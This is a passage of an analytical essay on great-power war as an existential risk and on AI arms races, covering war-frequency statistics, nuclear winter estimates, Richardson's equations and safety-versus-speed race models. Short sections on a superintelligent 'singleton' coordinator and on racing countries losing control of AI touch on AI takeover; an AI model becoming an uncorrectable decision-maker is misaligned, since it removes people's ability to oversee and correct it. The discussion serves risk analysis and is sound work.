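Missile defence seems to follow a worse pattern. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits. If each side fires 10, 5 missiles hit on average, and if each side fires 1,000, 500 hit. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Their example is an attack on a warship, but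 the arithmetic is more alarming for cities under nuclear attack, where the number of hits matters more than the percentage. Equal growth on both sides would make such a war far more destructive, even though the same percentage of missiles would hit.

A shift towards defence might not make states better off straight away, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence then takes many weapons and any war is large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. That last result is hard to apply to nuclear war, which could be both very quick and ruinous. If the other results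 are right, AI that gradually strengthened defence could leave states worse off before it made them better off.

### Shared interests

Both sides can lose almost everything in a war, so it is not a zero-sum contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that war's destruction and uncertainty give rivals reasons to settle, although each may still buy weapons to get a better deal.

Hirshleifer's difference formula shows how a smaller prize can make peace possible. With k at 0.04, two equally matched states will both choose to spend nothing on arms if the prize is worth 100 units of effort, but each would gain by arming if it were worth more. The model leaves out the damage that war does, but it implies that the more of the prize a war would destroy, the less reason there is to arm for it. AI that helped leaders see how much they would lose could therefore reduce the danger for both sides. Rivals may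 still fail to settle, for instance because neither trusts the other to keep its word.

People can also remove a human-caused risk by deciding to stop causing it, which they can't do with a natural hazard such as an asteroid. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled substances, and the ozone layer is recovering. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia chose to dismantle many of theirs, even though they remained rivals.

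The ozone agreement was much easier to reach than a disarmament treaty because a small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were available, and giving up old refrigerants didn't make a country easier to invade. Giving up nuclear weapons does, and governments have kept thousands of them. Governments can also reverse the cuts they have made, and China is expanding its arsenal. Human-caused risks can fall quickly when governments want them to, so they are not always less tractable than natural ones. AI may make a disarmament treaty easier to check, but it does not make governments willing to disarm.

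### Natural disasters depend on people too

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to studying existential risks mainly as dramatic events with a single cause. They borrow a formula from research on disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an eruption. Vulnerability is a weakness in human society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is how far the hazard can reach that weakness. Governments can't change the size of an eruption, but the famine that follows depends partly on food stocks and trade.

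The risk from a hazard can therefore change even if the hazard's strength doesn't. If AI halved the vulnerability of the world's food supply and export bans then doubled it, the gain would disappear, much as gains do in an arms race. Liu and colleagues also warn that an easy technical remedy can give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms. AI forecasts could have this effect if governments bought them instead of storing food.

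Natural pandemics are the hardest case to classify. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa reported Omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. It infected many people whose vaccines had protected them well against earlier variants, so the virus had in effect adapted to a defence. Within days, many governments banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects similar bans has a reason to delay reporting a new variant, even if its software detects it quickly.

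A virus is a much weaker adversary than a state. It evolves through random mutation and selection, so it cannot study a vaccine before release or use AI to plan around it. When researchers get better at predicting mutations, the virus does not gain the same ability. The argument about adversaries applies to natural pandemics mainly because governments react to one another.

The difference between natural and human-caused risk is therefore one of degree. AI helps most when the remaining problem is mostly scientific, as with finding asteroids, and least when it is mostly people responding to other people, as with war. The vulnerability critique weakens the simple contrast in the contest example but supports the reason behind that contrast.

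### A superintelligent coordinator

So far AI has only made each side's efforts more effective, without changing the contest between them. An aligned superintelligence might change the contest itself by finding settlements that diplomats had missed, detecting secret weapons programmes and enforcing agreements that governments don't trust each other to keep. If it could do all this, it might reduce the risk of war by as large a proportion as the risk from asteroids.

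*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes Bostrom on three conditions that would have to change. The first is that states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The second is that the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security is involved. The third is that people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The lack of a reliable way to coordinate matters most for war between great powers.

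*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that the first superintelligence could become a "singleton", a single decision-maker with no serious rival, and could protect the world from unaligned systems created later. This leaves open whose intentions the system would serve and why other countries would accept it.

If one country built the system alone, it could become too strong to resist and end the contest by imposing peace on its rivals. Any rival that saw this coming would have a reason to sabotage the project, or even to attack, before it was finished.

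Rivals could instead build the superintelligence together. They would first have to agree on its purposes and on who could change its instructions, and each would need to be confident that the others had no secret project. Meeting these conditions would already solve much of the coordination problem that the superintelligence was supposed to solve. Less capable AI might help them reach an agreement, but success would then depend on those weaker tools and on the governments' willingness to use them.

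A third possibility is that each country has its own superintelligence and the systems negotiate. They would probably make fewer mistakes than human diplomats and miss fewer chances for a deal. But a system that faithfully serves its government would also pursue the goals that put that government in conflict with others. When two governments insist on ruling the same territory, better negotiators may find a compromise only if both governments are willing to accept one.

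Citizens would have to consent as well as governments. Liu and colleagues note that AI surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but could also help a totalitarian government find and repress its opponents. Nielsen suggests "provably beneficial surveillance" as one possible way to protect against dangerous technology while preserving most of the benefits of liberal institutions, but admits to struggling with how to achieve that goal. A coordinator that nobody could correct or remove might prevent every future war and still cause an existential catastrophe by locking humanity into permanent tyranny.

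## How a war between great powers could become an existential catastrophe

A great-power war would have to become far worse than any past war to cause an existential catastrophe. Historical records give us a rough idea of how often great-power wars start, but they are much less useful for judging how bad one could get, because no past war came close to ending civilisation.

### How often great powers fight

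Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. At that rate, the chance of such a war is 2 per cent each year, and the chance of at least one in 80 years is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.98^80).

This calculation assumes that every year carries the same risk, whoever is in power and whatever weapons they have. It also depends on which wars count. Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, included any war with a great power on each side and an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He has also cited a calculation, based on five centuries of experience, that the leading states had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of avoiding war with each other for 44 years. That implies about 12 wars a century, presumably including many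 smaller ones.

The peace between great powers since 1945 is weak evidence that something has changed if they previously fought two wars a century, because one 80-year period in five would then be peaceful by luck. It would be strong evidence if they had fought 12 a century. The starting date is also arguable, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953.

### The dispute over the long peace

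In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war between states, civil war and genocide are all in decline. According to a summary from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, he attributes the decline mainly to democracy, trade and a general belief that war has become illegitimate. Others add nuclear deterrence, which makes war between nuclear powers look suicidal.

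Not all of these causes explain peace between great powers well. Democracies almost never fight each other, but the Soviet Union was not a democracy, and neither Russia nor China is one now. Trade probably helps, though not enough to explain the whole peace. Bruce Russett and John Oneal found that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic dependence lowered their risk of a deadly dispute by 32 per cent. World trade was also at a record high just before the First World War.

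Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, asked whether the long peace since the Second World War needs an explanation. He used the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. New wars began at a roughly constant rate, averaging one every 1.91 years. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the number of deaths fitted a power law, a distribution in which most events are small but a few are enormous. The chance that such a war kills at least x soldiers is proportional to x^(−0.53), so raising x tenfold makes wars that deadly only about 3.4 times rarer.

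Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. He kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones, so a war was as likely to be large after 1945 as before. He counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths as large. In reality, ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Periods at least as long and quiet as the second one appeared in 62 per cent of the simulations. The pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

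His model also gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. This figure depends heavily on that war itself, the only one of the 95 that was so deadly. If each of the roughly 52 wars that begin in a century had a 1-in-95 chance of being as deadly, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42 per cent.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion from the same database in his book *Only the Dead*. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that he found states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but found no long-term decline in how often wars happen or how deadly they are. He calculated that if the world keeps having 50 wars a century, there is a 13 per cent chance of one whose battle deaths exceed 1 per cent of the world's population.

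Both scholars showed that the data don't rule out a constant risk, but neither proved that the risk is constant, and later work has found more signs of change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the full range of battle deaths in the same 95 wars, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on the largest wars. They identified 1950 as the most likely date of a shift towards less deadly wars.

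Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that the database makes the 19th century look too peaceful, which hides any later decline in war. For that century it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. The researchers instead used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the pre-1950 rate of 1.34 wars a year, the next 61 years would have had about 82 wars, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000.

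The evidence for a slowdown in wars weakens as the wars get larger. When Spagat and colleagues count only wars above the median size, the chance of seeing so few without a real slowdown rises to about 3 per cent, and their results for the very largest wars are ambiguous. This is partly because large wars are rare. Even for wars above the median size, their test would miss a real 30 per cent slowdown more than half the time.

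Two newer statistical papers also find a change, but each relies on an important assumption. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds support for the long peace, but it treats 1914 and 1939 as likely turning points from the start. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds evidence from how often certain words appear in books, but it has to assume that the vocabulary and the wars changed at the same time.

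The best evidence about great powers comes from Europe. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) finds that wars between Western European great powers have become less frequent since well before 1945, so nuclear weapons can't be the only cause. But a great-power war today would more likely involve the United States, China, Russia or India. *Is War in Decline* (2025), a review of the debate, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general may not have. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted eight direct conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in its data, which begin in 1946.

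Wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, but nobody has shown that the largest wars have. Great-power wars make up only about 4 per cent of all wars, and a trend in the other 96 per cent is weak evidence about them.

### How likely is a war this century?

In 2022 Clare built a model that gives some weight to both sides of this dispute. If the risk has stayed at 2 per cent a year, the chance of the 77 years of peace up to then was 21 per cent. If the risk fell by 80 per cent after 1945, to 0.4 per cent a year, the chance was 73 per cent. Leaving aside the length of the peace, Clare put 65 per cent on constant risk and 35 per cent on a durable peace. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of constant risk:

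(0.65 × 0.21) / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) = 0.35

The probability of a durable peace is therefore 0.65. Over the next 77 years, the chance of war is 79 per cent under constant risk and 27 per cent under a durable peace. Weighting these by 0.35 and 0.65 gives about a 45 per cent chance of war by 2100.

Clare found that starting with an 80 per cent probability that the risk had stayed constant changed the estimate to 55 per cent, and starting with 40 per cent changed it to 35 per cent. The size of the fall in risk after 1945 is also a guess, and it affects the estimate about as much. If the risk had fallen by 95 per cent, the same method would give about 29 per cent.

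The current 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. The 2022 model implies 22 per cent, but the newer figure is a judgement that also reflects present tensions and the effects of AI. One forecast the profile cites is from the prediction site Metaculus, where users in March 2023 gave a 20 per cent chance of a third world war before 2050 with more than 10 million deaths.

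Expert opinion varies with the question. In a 2025 survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, about 40 per cent of more than 350 strategists expected another world war within ten years. This does not mean that they put the probability at 40 per cent. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a nuclear conflict killing more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was about 5 per cent among nuclear experts and 1 per cent among forecasters with strong records.

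### How large a war could get

A war can begin with an accident. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot noticed his mistake and turned back before the Soviet and American fighters met.

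Most wars start and grow because leaders choose to fight. Braumoeller argues that leaders hate to lose, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable but together produce a catastrophe nobody intended.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) measured how wars escalate by comparing each year's battle deaths with the previous year's. In data from 1946 to 2008, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall to a tenth. Two tenfold rises in a row would take a war from 10,000 deaths a year to a million. The largest civil wars tended to die down, but the risk of further escalation persisted in wars between states. Models without escalation could not produce wars as large as the real ones.

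These findings are a limited guide to a war between nuclear powers. Clauset and colleagues had data on only 97 year-to-year changes from wars between states, and yearly totals can't describe a nuclear exchange that lasts a few hours. Nuclear-armed states also have a strong reason to stop early. They still get into crises with each other but rarely let them become wars. When India and Pakistan fought in 1999, the war stayed small.

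Braumoeller estimated the chance of extinction by extending the power law far beyond the recorded wars. In his model, any new war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, which comes to about 1.5 per cent over 50 wars. In 2022 Clare doubled the chance per war to allow for civilian deaths, and lowered the number and severity of wars in the durable-peace case. These changes gave about a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100.

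An extinction-level war would be more than 100 times the size of the Second World War, and there are good reasons to doubt that the power law holds at that scale. Governments would want to stop long before everyone was dead, and armies might no longer be able to fight. Other curves fit the recorded wars about as well and can give much smaller chances of an extreme one. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a critique of Clare's estimate, instead measures each year's war deaths as a share of world population. Clare replied that scholars of international relations rarely measure war this way. On the other hand, much of the data comes from wars fought with cannons and horses, so the power law would underestimate the danger of wars fought with modern weapons.

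80,000 Hours now considers 1.5 per cent too high and estimates the chance of an extinction-level war this century at 0.025 to 1 per cent. The lower end is the sum of guesses of about 0.005 per cent each for nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war. The nuclear guess is half of the organisation's 0.01 per cent estimate for all direct nuclear risk, which is itself a tenth of Ord's. 80,000 Hours then doubles the whole range to allow for wars that do permanent damage without killing everyone.

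| Estimate | Great-power war | Extinction-level war | Existential catastrophe from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 2022 | 45% by 2100 | about 1% by 2100 | 1 to 2% by 2100 |
| 80,000 Hours, current profile | about 33% before 2050 | 0.025 to 1% this century | 0.05 to 2% this century |
| Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety, responding to Clare's 2022 figures | 23.5% this century | 0.1% this century | no figure |

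### Nuclear winter and famine

A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people within hours, but most of the world's population lives far from any likely target. Nuclear winter is the main way such a war could kill billions. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The soot would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests.

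In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the famine that could follow a nuclear war. They assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In their models, food production from crops fell by about 90 per cent within three or four years, and more than 5 billion people could starve. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion. Both totals assume that international food trade stops.

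Critics mostly dispute how much soot would get that high. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires after a war between India and Pakistan. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the climate hardly changed. Robock's group replied that the simulated fires burned in a suburb, which had too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city.

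Congress ordered a review of this research from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), considered four scenarios, ranging from a single detonation to large exchanges, but left out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties and missing data at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and it recommended that researchers run their models on the same cases and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war* reports that the message at the launch was that research should look at the whole range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases.

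The study therefore doesn't settle whether nuclear winter would happen. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated an 11 per cent chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter, assuming the main climate studies are correct. Clare lowered this to about 5 per cent because other scientists dispute those studies.

Even a severe famine would probably leave survivors. Metaculus users gave a 45 per cent chance that a war with at least 1,000 nuclear detonations would kill more than 4 billion people, but only a 2 per cent chance that it would cause extinction.

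### Pathogens and future weapons

An engineered pathogen could reach people whom a nuclear war would spare, because infected travellers would carry it to countries that had stayed out of the fighting. Soviet leaders ran a biological weapons programme for decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people. A government losing a war might also release a pathogen in desperation. The risk of the disease spreading back to the attacker's own population makes deliberate use less likely, but it does not prevent accidents.

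In a second model that Clare published in 2022, weapons that don't exist yet account for more than 99 per cent of the risk. He thought it more likely than not that states would develop transformative new weapons this century. If they then fought a great-power war, he put the chance that they would use these weapons at 30 to 70 per cent, and the chance that this use would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.5 to 25 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of development, multiplying the low figures gives a 0.075 per cent chance of catastrophe in a war, and multiplying the high ones gives almost 9 per cent. Most of this roughly hundredfold difference comes from his uncertainty about whether using the weapons would cause an existential catastrophe.

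### Would the survivors recover?

The weakest step in the argument is from the death of most people to a loss from which humanity never recovers. Rodriguez considered a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity and left 800,000 survivors. If they lived in 80 separate groups, each with a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all the groups would die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600.

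This calculation treats each group's fate as independent. Years of cold or a persistent pathogen would threaten every group at once, so the true chance of extinction could be much higher. The calculation also leaves out outcomes short of extinction. 80,000 Hours guesses that survivors would eventually rebuild an industrial civilisation, but points out that they would have few intact economies to help them. After the Second World War, the United States gave western Europe about $150 billion in today's money. A much larger war might leave no country able to do the same, and a long recovery would expose survivors to other disasters.

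A war could also do permanent damage if a victorious dictatorship used modern surveillance to stay in power for ever. In 2022 Clare put the chance of this at about 1 in 10,000 if a great-power war happened, by multiplying a 1 per cent chance of a global totalitarian takeover by a 1 per cent chance that it would last for ever. Better surveillance would raise the chance of such a takeover lasting.

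### How tension does damage without a catastrophe

War is also an existential risk factor because it can increase other dangers. Ord guesses that war adds about 1.7 percentage points to total existential risk, including these indirect effects. His guess is near the top of the range that 80,000 Hours gives for direct effects alone.

Much of this harm can come from tension between governments that never fight. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American actions over Taiwan. That same year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian delegation reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. Governments that expect a war also spend more on new weapons and take bigger risks in developing them. Once the weapons exist, someone may use them by accident.

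A war that humanity survived would still change who makes the rules. Five victors of the Second World War still hold the permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. The effect isn't always bad, since that war left the world with fewer fascist governments and more democracies. But the effect could matter far more if a war came shortly before people built very advanced AI, because the winners might decide what that AI was used for.

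Clare pointed out in 2022 that tension can also reduce risk. Frightened governments invest in defences, some of which would also help with accidents. Better vaccines, for example, work whether an enemy released the pathogen or a laboratory leaked it. A divided world may also try a wider range of policies, so that one mistake does less damage. COVID-19 could have been worse if every country had copied the same bad response. Clare was so unsure how these effects balance that he left tension out of his model. The current 80,000 Hours profile takes a firmer view, that lower tension would probably reduce total existential risk. That seems right for most dangers, because governments could build most of these defences in peacetime, while treaties and shared inspections need some trust between rivals.

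## How an AI arms race feeds itself and weakens safety

Tension between great powers can drive an AI race in which each side's progress gives the other a reason to speed up. Either side can go faster by spending less time on safety.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model gives the rate at which two countries' stocks of arms, x and y, change over time:

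dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first country builds faster the more arms its rival has (ky) and slower the more it has itself (−ax), because arms are expensive to keep. The constant g is its grievance, the hostility that would make it arm even if neither side had weapons. The second country follows the same rule with its own constants, l, b and h. Before 1914, for example, Britain tried to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so its shipbuilding depended directly on theirs.

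If the two countries are identical and start with the same stock, both stocks stop changing when they reach g/(a − k). The table shows this level when a and g are both 1.

| Reaction to the rival's arms, k | Steady level of arms on each side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | none, because both stocks keep growing |

Raising k from 0 to 0.1 adds only about a ninth to each side's arms, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles them. A little more suspicion therefore does the most harm between countries that already react strongly to each other. Halving both countries' grievance would halve the steady level of arms, but it would not stop a race in which k is above 1.

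Extra countries make an arms race less stable. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries can have a runaway race even if any two of them alone would settle down. For example, two countries with a reaction strength k of 0.6 settle at 2.5 units each. If three countries each react that strongly to both of the others, each country's combined reaction is 1.2, which is more than the burden of 1, so the race never settles.

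AI would raise the steady level only if it made the reaction grow compared with the burden. If it just sped everything up, doubling k, a and g, the two countries would reach the same level in half the time. The reaction could grow if officials came to believe that a small gap in AI might decide a war, since each advance by the rival would then look more threatening. AI could also reduce the burden. Unlike battleships, the chips and models that help an army can also earn money for companies, so a country may take much longer to tire of buying them.

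Richardson's model has fitted real arms races poorly. He tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth as support. But as Smith explains, spending would also grow exponentially if arms manufacturers and generals pushed it up inside each country, or if both sides were reacting to a third. Most reviews of later research have found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. From 1962 to 1997, India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most rivals did, but the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both openly became nuclear powers.

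The equations also don't model the decision to go to war, and a runaway race could end in bankruptcy rather than war. Richardson wrote that they describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". They are more useful for showing what makes a race run away than for predicting how many weapons a country will build.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Richardson's equations leave out the danger that a new technology will go wrong. This danger is central to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

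Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here, e is the team's enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

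Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.9 and B chooses 0.5, A scores −0.1 and B scores 0. The weaker team wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A can retake the lead by lowering its own safety, B can respond by lowering its safety further, and the cycle can repeat.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, we can work out where this undercutting stops. A's lead in capability is 0.3, so B can win only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 below A's. Winning that way gives B a payoff of about s − 0.3, where s is A's safety level. Letting A win gives B s(1 − e), where e is enmity. B stops competing when these payoffs are equal, which happens when s = 0.3/e. With an enmity of 1, A's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40 per cent. A close race is dangerous even though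 the more capable team wins it. If A's lead were only 0.1, the chance of disaster with an enmity of 1 would be 90 per cent.

If instead no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. It also raises the risk of disaster by ε/n, since it has a 1 in n chance of being the winner. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, the safety level is 0.5.

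Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for the average risk both when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table shows the results of these formulas for four cases.

| Teams | Enmity, e | Range of capability, μ | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
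| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. So does a wider range of capability, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. More teams usually increase the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

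The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take risks with safety.

These percentages follow from the rules of the game and are not estimates of real danger. The most questionable rule is that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Some safety work, such as making software follow instructions, also makes a product more useful, so companies have no reason to cut it to win. The model applies best to precautions that only cause delay, such as long tests before release.

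AI companies do appear to cut such precautions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that companies sometimes held back finished models for many months in the past, but that outside testing now typically lasts days or weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

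### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between capability and safety but gives the side with the lower score some chance of winning. It uses Hirshleifer's difference formula, in which a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). The m is the race's decisiveness, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A state with a lead of 0.3 has a 57 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95 per cent chance when m is 10.

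More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, sharing this information makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

Learning where they stand in the race can calm some rivals and alarm others. States that discover a wide gap have less reason to compete, since the one behind is unlikely to catch up, but those that find they are nearly level may cut safety drastically. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains nearly level states little, so the calming effect is larger.

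Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles, while the United States had 40. Accurate information might have prevented much of that build-up. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States responded by giving its own delayed satellite programme a higher priority.

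These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they don't test the model, because it is hard to measure how decisive those races were or how much risk each side accepted. If the model is right, exaggerated claims about AI can be dangerous in themselves, because officials who wrongly believe that a little more effort will guarantee victory will behave as though the race were highly decisive.

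The side that loses an AI race can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing side's safety level affect the outcome in their model, the danger rose. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, and the side that is behind tends to be less careful. This version of the model seems closer to real AI development, because companies that are behind still train and release powerful systems.

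Secrecy also looks worse once rivals can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would hurt both. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, because a firm that can't tell whether its rival has slowed down has little reason to stay slow itself. Not knowing a rival's capabilities may still be safest in a single contest with no chance of agreement.

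### What is unusual about AI races

A government can count a rival's missile silos in satellite photographs, but it can't measure the rival's AI capability that way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even the tests researchers use to measure AI are imprecise and often wrong. Large data centres are visible and give some idea of a country's capability, but a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips without outsiders noticing. Companies may also keep their best systems to themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by assuming that rivals observe a firm's progress only after a delay, when the firm releases it. A government that must guess may assume the worst, which in Richardson's terms raises k.

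Software is also easy to copy. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gets the result of an enormous investment for very little. The collection by Kreps and colleagues cites RAND research that found leading companies were years away from reliably protecting their systems against the most capable state hackers. Theft narrows the gap between rivals without making the thief more careful, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a narrower gap means less safety. If team B stole enough to cut team A's lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk of disaster at an enmity of 1 would rise from 70 to 90 per cent.

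The same AI system can often do civilian and military work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars therefore tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, although they agree that it could include one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this overlap makes limits hard to check. Inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons. To check how a country uses AI, they might need to see code and data that would reveal both commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Two rival governments may then prefer to keep competing even when both would gain from restraint.

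A lead in AI may also compound, because AI can help to build better AI. If one country starts 20 per cent ahead and its better AI lets it improve by 60 per cent a year while its rival improves by 50 per cent, it will be about 66 per cent ahead after five years. If both improved at the same rate, its lead would stay at 20 per cent. This possibility makes people fear that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Richardson's equations don't describe this kind of contest well, because they assume that a country becomes less eager to build arms as its own arsenal grows, whereas a compounding lead makes each further step more rewarding.

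Talk of an arms race can help start one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, argues that the arms-race story is a political tool for resisting regulation at home and reducing international agreements to vague statements of principle. Rivals who see regulation weaken may conclude that the race is real.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI.

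The country that starts an AI race could lose it, since at most one country can come first. An American effort to get ahead could push China into a race it had not clearly entered, and China might win.

War becomes more likely if governments disagree about who is stronger, hand military decisions to machines or fear that a rival is about to pull ahead. Past arms races give only a rough idea of how large this danger is. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that arms races are most dangerous between existing rivals, such as the United States and China. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1997 study that found that races between bitter rivals, or involving nuclear weapons, did not raise the chance of war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that the effect of AI racing on great-power war is uncertain and may be modest.

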